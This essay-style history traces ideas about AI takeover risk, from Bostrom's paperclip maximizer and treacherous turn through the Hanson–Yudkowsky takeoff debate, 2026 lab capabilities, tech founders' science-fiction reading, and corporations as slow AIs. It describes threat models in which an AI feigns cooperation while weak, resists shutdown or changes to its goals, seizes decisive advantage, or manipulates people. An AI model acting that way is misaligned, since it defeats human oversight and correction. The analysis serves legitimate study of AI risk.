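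One of Bostrom's whimpers results from competition between minds that run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. Some of these minds, which he called "hobbyists", spend part of their resources on unproductive activities such as play. Minds that spend everything on growth will own a larger and larger share of the world, and without strong property rights the hobbyists may die out. This can happen without any machine malfunctioning or rebelling. Bostrom suggested that a society could tax the non-hobbyists, but rival societies that didn't would overtake it, so the policy might need a single authority over everyone. He called such an authority a singleton and said it could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

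Bostrom therefore considered institutions, but only some of the harm they can do. His definition of existential risk excludes damage that humanity could recover from. The electricity company whose software holds back supply on cold evenings would not qualify unless its power became permanent and worldwide. Someone who adopts this definition will study world tyranny and pass over monopolies, whether or not they read science fiction as a child.

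Bostrom's proposals in 2002 also relied heavily on governments. He wanted countries to share the cost of reducing existential risks and to build an international security system that could prevent arms races. He thought they might have to use force against a country that refused controls on nanotechnology capable of destroying all life. He doubted that a ban on a profitable technology could be fully effective, so he proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He counted superintelligence among the protective technologies worth having early, because it could help with the other dangers.

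### Good-story bias

In the same paper, Bostrom warned about fiction's influence five years before Yudkowsky's essay on the subject. If television, films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, he argued, people will overestimate the chance of events that make a good story because those events feel familiar, an error he called "good-story bias". Like Yudkowsky later, he gave the example of sudden extinction, which hardly any film shows but which may be much more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat robot soldiers.

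Bostrom suggested that people correct for the bias by raising their estimates for dull scenarios and lowering them for exciting ones. He didn't measure the bias or say how large the correction should be. The advice also applies to his own list, because a superintelligence that kills everyone at once, though dull by Hollywood standards, is still more gripping than property rights among software minds. A reader who followed the advice consistently would pay more attention to the hobbyists.

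### Paperclips

Bostrom's best-known example appeared in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no hostility towards people, but it resists any attempt to change its goal and turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. According to LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer* page, the example came from conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and paperclips appealed partly because nobody has strong feelings about them.

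Retellings of the paperclip example often add a business. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) describes an AI assigned to improve a paperclip factory's output. Bostrom's paper has only "a well-meaning team of programmers" who make a big mistake, and no factory owner. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang later read the example as an unintended portrait of companies.

Bostrom had considered and rejected the idea that a company could be a superintelligence. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Corporations can do things that no individual can, but he thought them too loosely integrated to count as intellects. He pointed out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves out the organizations that Norbert Wiener had called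 "machines of flesh and blood", which can pursue a bad goal even if they can't hold a conversation.

Bostrom gave two ways in which the creators of a superintelligence might fail to make it benevolent. They might deliberately build it to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it, or the programmers might make a mistake. He spent more of the paper on the design of goals because he thought the move from human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years". The first such machine might also have no rivals. Nobody would then have time to correct it or its owners, so the outcome would depend on the goal it started with.

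### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom was writing a book about many existential risks when the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. He moved it to a new file, which became *Superintelligence*. The central argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence and goals can vary separately, so a very capable machine could want almost anything. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had named this the orthogonality thesis.
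2. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.
3. A machine that understands this may cooperate while it is weak and attack when it is strong enough to win. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn.
4. If one project improves much faster than its rivals, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough for "complete world domination", in a phrase that *counter considerations on ai arms races* quotes from the book.
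5. People therefore need to know how to control the machine before anyone builds it.

Bostrom described the speed of improvement with the equation d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *I* is the machine's intelligence, *O* is the effort and skill going into improving it, and *R* is "recalcitrance", or how hard the machine is to improve. If the machine takes over this work and *O* rises in proportion to *I*, the pattern of growth depends on *R*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If *R* falls, each doubling takes less time than the last.

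Wilks (2019), an AI researcher, called this equation decorative mathematics in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, and he had reason to complain, because nobody could measure either quantity. The equation identifies what people disagree about, but it can't settle the disagreement. Bostrom thought the change was more likely to take anywhere from minutes to years than to take decades. He also discussed how a race might lead projects to neglect safety, and argued that they should collaborate.

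| | Bostrom, 2002: faulty machine | Bostrom, 2002: world regime | Bostrom, 2003 | *Superintelligence*, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the machine? | Designers he does not identify | A small group that wants control | Well-meaning programmers, or people serving themselves | Whichever project is ahead |
| What is the source of danger? | A mistaken goal | The owners' values | A goal that leaves out most people, or all of them | A goal with no place for people, and no rival to stop it |
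| How fast does it come? | He gives no date | Suddenly, and then it lasts | Perhaps within days | More likely minutes to years than decades |
| What goes wrong? | Extinction, or a future built on the mistake | Permanent tyranny | Everything becomes paperclips, or a few people benefit | The machine takes over |
| Who can fix it? | Designers, in advance | Nobody, once the regime is stable | Designers, in advance | Designers who solve control first, preferably together |

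### Did the stories reach him anyway?

Wilks thought science fiction had motivated Bostrom's book. He admitted that Bostrom mentions none in his account of the machine's sudden attack, but he found it hard not to see HAL behind it. HAL was the only one of its kind and had a fixed goal unknown to the crew. Wilks also detected "a boyhood attraction to monsters and scifi", partly because the book describes monsters carrying off girls in flimsy dresses.

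Bostrom's testimony contradicts the remark about his boyhood. Bostrom got the pulp monsters from his friend Yudkowsky, who was warning against the pulps. In 2012 Bostrom quoted Yudkowsky's comments on old pulp magazine covers as an example of the mistake of assuming that an alien would have human desires.

Luke Muehlhauser found a different precedent for the treacherous turn in the timeline he posted as lukeprog. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Neither Muehlhauser nor the critic who made the comparison with HAL produced evidence that Bostrom had borrowed from these stories.

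There is much better evidence that ideas reached Bostrom through people who did read science fiction. He joined the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, while he was a graduate student in London, and later hired two of its members, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler. He often corresponded with Yudkowsky. His 2003 paper cites Vinge's 1993 essay for the idea of a sudden change, and two works by Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser wrote that many ideas first proposed on the list were later developed in public by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others. Khatchadourian similarly thought Bostrom's achievement was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the edges of academic thought.

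Bostrom also came to the subject through philosophy, where an interest in human extinction could develop without fiction. His doctoral thesis centred on the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability to estimate how long humanity will last. In his 2002 paper he cites and thanks the philosopher John Leslie, who had written a book on human extinction.

These facts support both readings. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on science fiction, since none of its five steps relies on a story, but he developed it among people who loved the genre, and he might never have heard some of its parts without them. As far as the documents show, he mostly took arguments from them that they had already turned into essays. A person can therefore come to fear a rogue superintelligence without reading science fiction, but Bostrom's case can't show that the idea would have spread if nobody had read any.

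Bostrom may have absorbed the attitude of science fiction's engineer-hero. Khatchadourian sensed at the institute a belief that a few technically minded people, working in obscurity and against the consensus, might save the world. Yet the institute had named its meeting rooms after two real Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. Arkhipov restrained an institution from the inside when he talked his captain out of a nuclear strike during the Cuban missile crisis.

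### Could one project overtake the world?

The economist Robin Hanson belonged to the same circle. He had organised a discussion of Vinge's singularity in the Extropians' magazine, Bostrom thanked him in the 2002 paper, and he later became an associate of Bostrom's institute. But he rejected the idea of a lone project taking over the world. He expected computer copies of human brains to transform the economy, while Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself enough in weeks, or even hours, to take over. They argued about it on their shared blog in late 2008.

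Hanson and Yudkowsky began with UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to develop a set of tools that improve one another, keep the best ones secret, and expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. He then described the nearest real attempt, which began in 1962 when the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in 1968. He was right about what computers would become, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up.

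Hanson did not think that a few more good ideas would have saved it. Useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company that hides its work goes without that community's help and money, but one that sells its work gives rivals something to copy. He agreed that a single winner is possible, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every other on Earth. But farming and industry spread more evenly, mainly, he thought, because information leaked.

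Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. Engelbart's tools helped people work, but the same human brains still did the thinking, whereas an AI could improve the part that thinks. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the arrival of human brains, and thought that farming set "too low a standard". He added that an AI could seize poorly defended computers on the internet and keep rivals off them.

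Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback with researchers who are themselves software, running on the computers they design. Let *y* be the amount of research time they have experienced, and suppose their speed grows as e^*y*. Then d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where *C* is a constant. As the calendar date *t* approaches *C*, the research time they have experienced grows without limit. Yudkowsky thought progress could speed up enormously before it stopped, but he didn't expect *y* to become infinite, because computers can't keep improving forever.

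The debate depends on how lumpy intelligence is. If it comes from a few deep insights, one team might find them first and leave everyone behind, but if it consists of thousands of separate skills, no small team can improve all of them faster than the rest of the world. Hanson repeated the objection when *Superintelligence* came out, complaining that Bostrom had assumed the sudden leap instead of arguing for it. He compared this to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining a blacksmith forging it alone.

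Neither man could prove his case in 2008. Hanson had better historical evidence about inventions, but none of those inventions could do research. Yudkowsky proposed a mechanism that might make AI different, but had no example of it working. They belonged to the same circle and wrote for the same blog, but disagreed because they made different assumptions about how innovation works.

### What a one-year lead is worth

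Suppose two projects improve at the same steady rate, and one is a year ahead. If *L* is the length of the lead and *D* is the time in which capability doubles, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is four doublings ahead, or 2⁴ = 16 times as capable. If it doubles every three years, the leader is only 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26 times as capable.

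A country or company that is 26% ahead still has to bargain with its rivals and obey their regulators, or at least fear them, while one that is 16 times ahead might not. The idea of a lone project therefore follows from an assumption about speed, regardless of its author's taste in fiction. Anyone who expects slow progress will expect many competitors and be more interested in laws and markets. The calculation leaves out copying, which shrinks a lead, and any extra speed that the leader gains from using its own AI, which extends it. It also doesn't show how large a lead must be before the leader can ignore everyone else.

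Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, applied similar reasoning to a gradual takeoff. If AI repeats the Industrial Revolution ten to a hundred times faster, six months will contain as much change as five to fifty years did then, and a project six months ahead could be very hard to resist. He later said in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version.

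### The builders in 2026

As of December 2026, the small project working alone looks like a poor prediction. Three enormous companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest public models. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

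Their rivals are also close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best downloadable American model was about six months behind. This fits Hanson's expectation that information would leak and competitors would keep up.

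His timing was much further off. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away. METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

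At that rate, a company with a three-month lead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival can (2^(3/3.6)), and one with a full year's lead can handle tasks about ten times as long. For a three-month lead to give a factor of 16, capability would have to double about every 23 days. Handling longer tasks is not the same as having power over the world, but the figures show why several companies can still compete even though progress is fast.

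Part of Yudkowsky's feedback loop now exists. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up from AI that October, but Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in a November interview that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. If this shortens the doubling time further, a lead of a few months will become more valuable.

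The leaders' advantage may also be larger than the gap between public models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. If they keep their best models private and use them for research, they will be following something like UberTool's plan, with far more money than Hanson's imaginary investor could risk.

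Some people now apply the argument about leads to countries. *Counter considerations on ai arms races* examines whether AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to have "robust military superiority" and to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition's strategy. Even if the AI were perfectly obedient, those countries would still depend on how the coalition chose to use its lead.

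## What AI researchers and laboratory founders read, 2010 to 2026

Nick Bostrom says he hardly read science fiction, but several founders of the companies now building advanced AI talk about it often. The author they praise most is Iain M. Banks, a Scottish socialist who wrote about kindly machines and belongs to none of the three traditions. There is much less evidence about ordinary AI researchers, because before 2022 hardly anyone had asked them what they read.

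### Twenty researchers and their books

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2022), in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. Combining the interviews with earlier evidence, they found that literature plays a part in what researchers study, why they enter the field, how they form a community, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they picture future societies.

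In Dillon's own summary of the study, one researcher cited Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to become an expert in cognitive robotics, like a real Susan Calvin. Another, who works on computers that deal with human emotion, thought Agatha Christie's detective novels had improved her understanding of how people behave. Two communal areas at a major British AI research centre are named after Asimov and Banks, and one researcher took this to mean she should read them. Dillon notes that shared reading helps unite a group but may also shut out newcomers. The interviews suggested that white British and American men had written most of the influential stories.

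On ethics, one researcher used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about minds, and another said that Flaubert's *Madame Bovary* had helped to develop an ethical self-consciousness. On future societies, researchers named Banks's novels and Kim Stanley Robinson's trilogy about settling Mars, and cited the Bloomsbury group, a circle of English writers and artists, as a model for life without work. In these examples, Asimov inspired one person's career and had a room named after him, but nobody credited him with a theory of how AI might go wrong.

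The study is a small pilot in one country. Even if the interviewers had chosen their twenty people at random, they would have had about a 12% chance of missing a view held by one researcher in ten (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). British researchers may know Banks better than Americans do. Above all, the interviews covered reading in general, so they can't show whether stories shaped anyone's idea of AI risk.

Few other studies existed. Willard McCarty, who edits the journal that published this one, asked a humanities mailing list that August for thorough work on AI and science fiction. The replies in *artificial intelligence and science fiction* (Baker, Royar and Schaffer, 2022) were mostly titles of stories and films. McCarty quoted the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who defined the field's aim as getting computers to "behave the way they do in the movies", and thought Levesque might be serious.

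### The founders and the Culture

Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, describe a galactic civilisation without poverty or compulsory work. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its spaceships and artificial worlds. Most Minds are benevolent, and they look after humans, whose status Banks described as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". One of the last two men in Campbell's *The Last Evolution* had also called humanity a parasite, but Banks's humans survive and mostly enjoy their lives.

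Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, collected what technology leaders have said about these books.

| Founder | What he said or chose | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" | A Twitter post, 2018 |
| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind | Called the series "brilliant", "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future" | A Twitter post, 2018, and a podcast interview, 2023 |
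| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Wrote that "The Culture's values are a winning strategy" | His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | Called the series "a huge personal favourite" | Remarks about a planned television version |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Chose *The Player of Games* | His public reading list, 2015 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No statement that they cite | Commentators connect his company with the Culture |

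Altman appears here because Boucher and McAvan's abstract lists him among the readers of Banks, though their article cites nothing he said to support this. In Hassabis's remark, "AGI" means artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.

Musk has borrowed the most from Banks. He registered his family office as Excession, the title of a Culture novel. According to The Guardian, SpaceX's landing barges carry the names of Banks's spaceships, and the "neural lace" in the novels directly inspired Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Boucher and McAvan say the rockets, not the barges, carry the ship names. Musk also reads older science fiction and has recommended Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*. His AI system Grok takes its name from a Martian word in Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*. The Guardian traces his wish to colonise Mars to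 Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

Nautilus suggests that almost every technology billionaire was influenced by a science fiction novel he read as a teenager. It names *Stranger in a Strange Land* for Bill Gates, *Snow Crash* for Google's Sergey Brin, and the Culture series for Jeff Bezos. But Bezos was twenty-three when the first Culture novel came out. People can become fond of a book because it suits a career they have already chosen.

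The quotations show that these men admire Banks, but not that he changed their minds. Hassabis comes closest to claiming influence when he calls the books formative. None of the quotations is about danger. In a 2020 podcast, Hassabis said the series showed what life in the universe would be like once humanity "has built AI and co-exists with it", which was the result he hoped for.

Banks's popularity makes it harder to blame the Golden Age for the founders' outlook. In his novels the Minds usually work well, so no engineer has to find a fault in them, and the stories take place long after anyone had to worry about building the first one safely. Banks also left capitalism out of the Culture, so no company owns the Minds, and the novels don't explain how an AI owned by Amazon or Google would become one that nobody owns. A reader of this socialist utopia could therefore overlook corporate power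 as easily as a reader of *Astounding*.

Banks saw the danger in handing society over to machines. The main character of *Consider Phlebas*, one of the novels Hassabis singles out, fights for the Culture's religious enemies. Asked why, he tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines", and says that the Culture's enemies, despite their cruelty, are on the side of life.

*The Player of Games* raises a similar problem. The Culture's machines manoeuvre a man into entering a tournament in an empire that assigns rank by skill at an enormous board game. At the end, a disguised drone reflects a shot meant for the player, the emperor dies, and his empire falls into chaos. Amodei cites the novel for the success of the Culture's values, while Boucher and McAvan emphasise the manipulation. A reader could find a warning about superintelligence in machines that achieve a good result by deceiving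 the person who works for them.

### The charge of misreading

In 2021 the writer and game designer Alex Blechman posted a joke in which a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a warning and a technology company then proudly announces that it has built one. The novelist Charles Stross turned the joke into an accusation in Scientific American's *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction* (2023), writing that tech billionaires had mistaken "cautionary tales and entertainments for a road map".

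Stross's examples included Musk's plans for Mars, Bezos's interest in orbital habitats, and Peter Thiel's funding of AI, longer life and "seasteading", or building independent settlements at sea. He also cited the $10 billion Zuckerberg had spent on the Metaverse, a virtual world from *Snow Crash*. He blamed the genre itself, arguing that Hugo Gernsback's magazines promoted capitalist success, technical solutions and frontier colonialism, and that Campbell, who was a racist, promoted his own authors. He said later writers recycled this material because they had to entertain an audience that expected it.

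Noah Smith replied in *In defense of science fiction* (Noahpinion) that Stross had made two nearly opposite charges. One was that billionaires had misunderstood well-meant warnings, and the other was that they had correctly understood the bad politics Gernsback and Campbell spread through their magazines. Smith also found hardly any warnings on Stross's list, since science fiction usually treats space settlement and longer lives as good.

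Smith's best argument is that entrepreneurs' existing views probably shape what they take from science fiction. Anyone who reads widely in the genre will find an Ursula Le Guin for every Heinlein, so entrepreneurs who learn from it that entrepreneurs are admirable were probably hoping to hear that. He admitted that he couldn't prove this, and that the effect of literature on politics is very hard to test. It is similarly uncertain whether stories about engineers shaped the views of the early writers on AI risk who liked them.

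Smith accepted that people sometimes take a warning as an invitation. After Michael Lewis published *Liar's Poker*, about the excesses of bond trading in the 1980s, fans asked him how to get into the business. But Smith was too quick to defend the Metaverse. *Snow Crash* is a satire, even if fiction often presents virtual worlds as attractive.

Ali Rıza Taşkale makes this point in Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026). The hero of *Snow Crash* has dignity only in the virtual world, which Taşkale calls a consolation prize for a society that has collapsed. Zuckerberg ignored this when he renamed Facebook "Meta" in 2021. Taşkale also cites Palantir, the company Thiel co-founded, which sells surveillance and data-analysis tools to governments. It is named after the seeing-stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. In Tolkien's story, one stone leads the wizard Saruman to his downfall,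 and another drives a ruler to madness and suicide.

Taşkale's own readings are open to question too. He praises the *Foundation* series as an argument for democratic institutions and accuses Musk of keeping only the lone visionary. But Asimov's visionary, Hari Seldon, uses mathematics to plan a civilisation's future without putting the plan to a vote, and part of the plan depends on scholars who stay hidden from the people they guide. Campbell, who had faith in experts, helped to invent Seldon's science, so Musk may have understood these books well.

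The critics also disagree about *Star Trek*. In January 2026, Musk told Pentagon leaders at SpaceX's base in Texas that he wanted to "make Star Trek real". Taşkale objects that Musk wants the ships without the society that had given up money and militarism. Big Think, in an article tied to Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), quotes Thiel explaining that the show has no money because a machine can make whatever people need. According to the article, calling this communism is a stretch. Thiel and Taşkale seem to agree about what the programme shows, but Thiel likes it less.

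Becker's book covers more than such odd interpretations. Programmable Mutter says it explains how the dreams of science fiction shaped Silicon Valley's dreams of technology in general. The founders' own statements make this claim about ambition plausible.

The historian Jill Lepore also objects to technology leaders' choice of books. Her 2026 book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* describes a future in which corporations' machines govern people without their consent. In an interview for Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she said that technology leaders want Heinlein and Asimov and have never read Octavia Butler, Le Guin or Ted Chiang. Chiang has compared companies to the runaway machines of fiction. Better Living Through Beowulf's *Tech Bros Stuck in Sci-Fi Childhood* quotes her as writing that such men don't treat science fiction as "a literary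 text or a set of cautionary tales".

Lepore comes close to saying that different reading would have produced different fears, but her account of the reading is too simple. She grouped Asimov with "libertarian people from the 1950s", although The Guardian calls him a staunch left-winger. She didn't mention Banks in the interview. Her example of a source of Silicon Valley's libertarianism was a 1996 manifesto, "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", not a novel. The story she recommended most warmly, E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), is much older than the magazines. In it, people live alone in cells where a machine provides everything, and they die when it breaks down.

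The critics blame different books. Stross starts with Gernsback and Campbell. The journalist Sam Freedman, whom Boucher and McAvan quote, thinks that today's leaders grew up when cyberpunk dominated the genre and took its dystopias as prophecies of a world they must escape. Boucher and McAvan themselves concentrate on Banks. Wang and Farrell argue in *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?* (2026) that the industry presents its ambitions in terms of the 1950s fiction of Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, while the real future looks increasingly like Dick's, with "deranged billionaires" and machines that claim to be conscious.

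If all these kinds of fiction can lead to the same outlook, a better explanation may be that the founders are all rich and all run technology companies. Boucher and McAvan think that founders use a particular reading of Banks as a ready-made way to describe and justify their plans, but they avoid saying that the novels determined what anyone did. Taşkale likewise says he is claiming only that science fiction makes the projects easier to imagine and accept, not that it causes them.

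### From ambitions to fears

Nearly all these examples concern what rich men want to build. They may explain a rocket or a virtual world, but not why anyone expects an AI to escape human control. Smith does connect fiction with that fear, writing that people working on AI want something like the friendly robots of *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*, and want to avoid HAL or the machine in Ellison's "I Have No Mouth". He names no one who adopted a safety measure because of a story, though his claim sounds reasonable.

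In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. News reports linked two board members to the rationalists, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, and to effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Henry Farrell (2023), in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, called the debate about AI safety "an unintended consequence of genre fiction".

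Farrell's history begins with a science fiction cliché that the critic Dave Langford complained about in 1987, in which someone switches on the ultimate computer and asks it the ultimate question, and it replies that now there is a God. Farrell argues that this cliché merged with cyberpunk and that Vernor Vinge turned the result into the singularity. The rationalists then tried to work out how to constrain such a god, and the founders of AI laboratories borrowed their way of thinking.

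The middle of this history is well documented, since Yudkowsky recorded in 1998 what he had taken from Vinge. The evidence for the beginning is weaker. Vinge remembered struggling with Campbell's objection to a story and thinking about the progress of computer hardware, not about computers that become gods. Farrell asserts that, at the end of this history, the founders took over Yudkowsky's terms "wholesale", but he quotes no founder crediting Yudkowsky.

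In its founding announcement, OpenAI said that human-level AI could do great damage if "built or used incorrectly". That wording covers both a badly built machine that goes rogue and an obedient one whose misuse harms people. To address these risks, the founders set up a non-profit so that a leading laboratory could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They had considered the problem of ownership but underestimated how much the technology would cost, and the arrangement came under strain when OpenAI needed money for larger models and took a reported $13 billion from Microsoft.

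Farrell compares rationalism with dianetics, the therapy that Campbell promoted. Both came out of the world of science fiction, and he thinks the debate about AI risk rests on a blend of real science and "garbage ideas". He admits two large differences. The first is that machine learning works, whereas Scientology's devices do not. The second is that belief and income support each other in Scientology, because worried members buy more counselling, while someone who is truly afraid of AI has a reason not to sell it. Farrell sees the fight over Altman as a result of this conflict between fearing AI and selling it.

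The comparison is entertaining, but it doesn't show whether the fear is justified. A reader called Z made this objection under the post and asked Farrell to assess the risk of "something smarter than us, that doesn't want what we want" separately from the people who talk about it. Farrell had doubted that we could learn much from arguments about superhuman minds about real AI, which he described as a family of statistical techniques. That position is much harder to hold in 2026, when AI agents do part of OpenAI's research without help.

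Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres put more weight on ideology than on stories. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they grouped seven overlapping movements under one acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (belief in a coming singularity), cosmism (which looks forward to our descendants transforming the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future). Stross thinks that science fiction helped to spread cosmism, which began as a Russian mystical philosophy.

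Boucher and McAvan illustrate the group's values with Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital lives. If each counts as much as a living person, the roughly 10¹⁰ people on Earth make up one part in 10⁴⁸ of the total.

The same numbers could lead a person to neglect ordinary harm. If an action reduces the chance of extinction by *p*, its expected benefit is *p* × 10⁵⁸ lives, which is more than the entire present population whenever *p* is greater than 10⁻⁴⁸. Someone who judged actions only by this calculation would put even a tiny reduction in extinction risk ahead of preventing any harm people could recover from, including an electricity monopoly that leaves homes unheated. Boucher and McAvan call the implications genocidal, but they don't show that any founder makes decisions this way. If some do, their neglect of corporate power comes from moral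 arithmetic that they could have learned without reading a novel.

The acronym also hides a disagreement that matters for AI risk. Boucher and McAvan name Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to the singularity, and Yudkowsky, who warns against it, as the main figures in the same movement, so the label can't explain why Yudkowsky fears the singularity.

Taşkale quotes Gebru, who told an interviewer in 2023 that talk of existential risk "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool", and so lets companies avoid responsibility. Her criticism of this framing would apply whether the idea of a rogue machine came from *Astounding* or from mathematicians.

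Taşkale names one work of fiction in connection with AI safety, Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry applies scientific thinking to magic. Taşkale calls it foundational for the people who work on AI safety. It can't have been the source of Yudkowsky's warnings about unfriendly AI, because he had been making them for years when he began publishing it in 2010, but it may have brought readers to them.

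Boucher and McAvan argue that Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service in Banks's novels, which does wicked things for good ends, offers technology leaders a model for accepting unemployment and authoritarian politics now in return for abundance later. But they quote no founder on Special Circumstances, and they rely heavily on the name of Musk's family office. Superintelligent machines also plan these operations in the novels, so a reader who took the novels seriously might become more worried about AI.

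Science fiction may now also affect AI directly, without first persuading a founder or a researcher. Language models learn by predicting human writing, which includes many stories about computers that lie, rebel or refuse to let anyone switch them off. A model might imitate these characters when a user or a test puts it in a similar situation, so the stories could help to produce the behaviour they warned about. A resemblance to HAL would be weak evidence of imitation, because a model could also resist a shutdown in order to finish its task. Researchers could test the idea by training two otherwise identical models, one with the stories and one without, and checking whether the first behaves like the fictional computers much more often.

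## Companies as the danger, 2017 to 2026

In December 2017, the science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross argued, within two weeks of each other, that the runaway machine already existed in the form of the corporation. Chiang made the case in an essay for BuzzFeed News, and Stross in a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. Neither expected a superintelligent computer any time soon. Stross later accused billionaires of mistaking science fiction's warnings for a road map.

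### Strawberries and slow AIs

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that such a machine could outwit everyone but never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that people already live among such machines, and "we just call them corporations". Corporate managers can consider whether a plan is a good idea, but in his view capitalism doesn't reward them for it.

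His evidence came from ordinary business practices. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Google, Facebook and Amazon dominated their markets but avoided antitrust scrutiny because they didn't raise prices for consumers. Chiang found it ironic that technologists wanted to make AI "friendly" when nobody had taught companies ethics. He suspected that they preferred the problem of friendly AI because it was "simply more fun to think about" than regulation. His explanation is close to the hypothesis about engineers, except that he blamed Silicon Valley's libertarian habits rather than what people there had read.

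Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, called companies "very old, very slow" AIs. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law first let anyone register a company for a fee. Every company has an open goal, such as making cars or beer, and a hidden goal of bringing in revenue, because otherwise it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. A company can replace any of its people, including the chief executive, much as a body replaces its cells.

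Stross's main example was the car industry, which needs fuel, roads and favourable laws, and pays lobbyists to get them. He counted about one and a quarter million road deaths each year as a side effect of the drive to sell cars. He saw regulation as a remedy and credited it with seat belts and crumple zones, but thought it fails in two ways. Regulators need staff who understand an industry, and those people tend to come from it and sympathise with it. Regulators are also slow. Stross cited a remark from 1995 that the web went through five years of change every twelve months. By that measure, the web had gone through some eighty years of change by 2011, when the European Union's rule about cookies, which let websites track visitors, took effect.

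A Boing Boing article (2017) agreed with Stross that companies are slow AIs but disagreed about what had spoiled the web. Stross blamed the decision in the 1990s to fund it with advertising, which rewards sites for holding people's attention, even by upsetting them. The article argued that companies would have exploited users just as badly under a system of small payments, because financial deregulation had already made growth their highest aim. Stross's explanation implies that a different business model might have been enough to prevent the harm, while the article's implies that the remedy would have to come from financial law.

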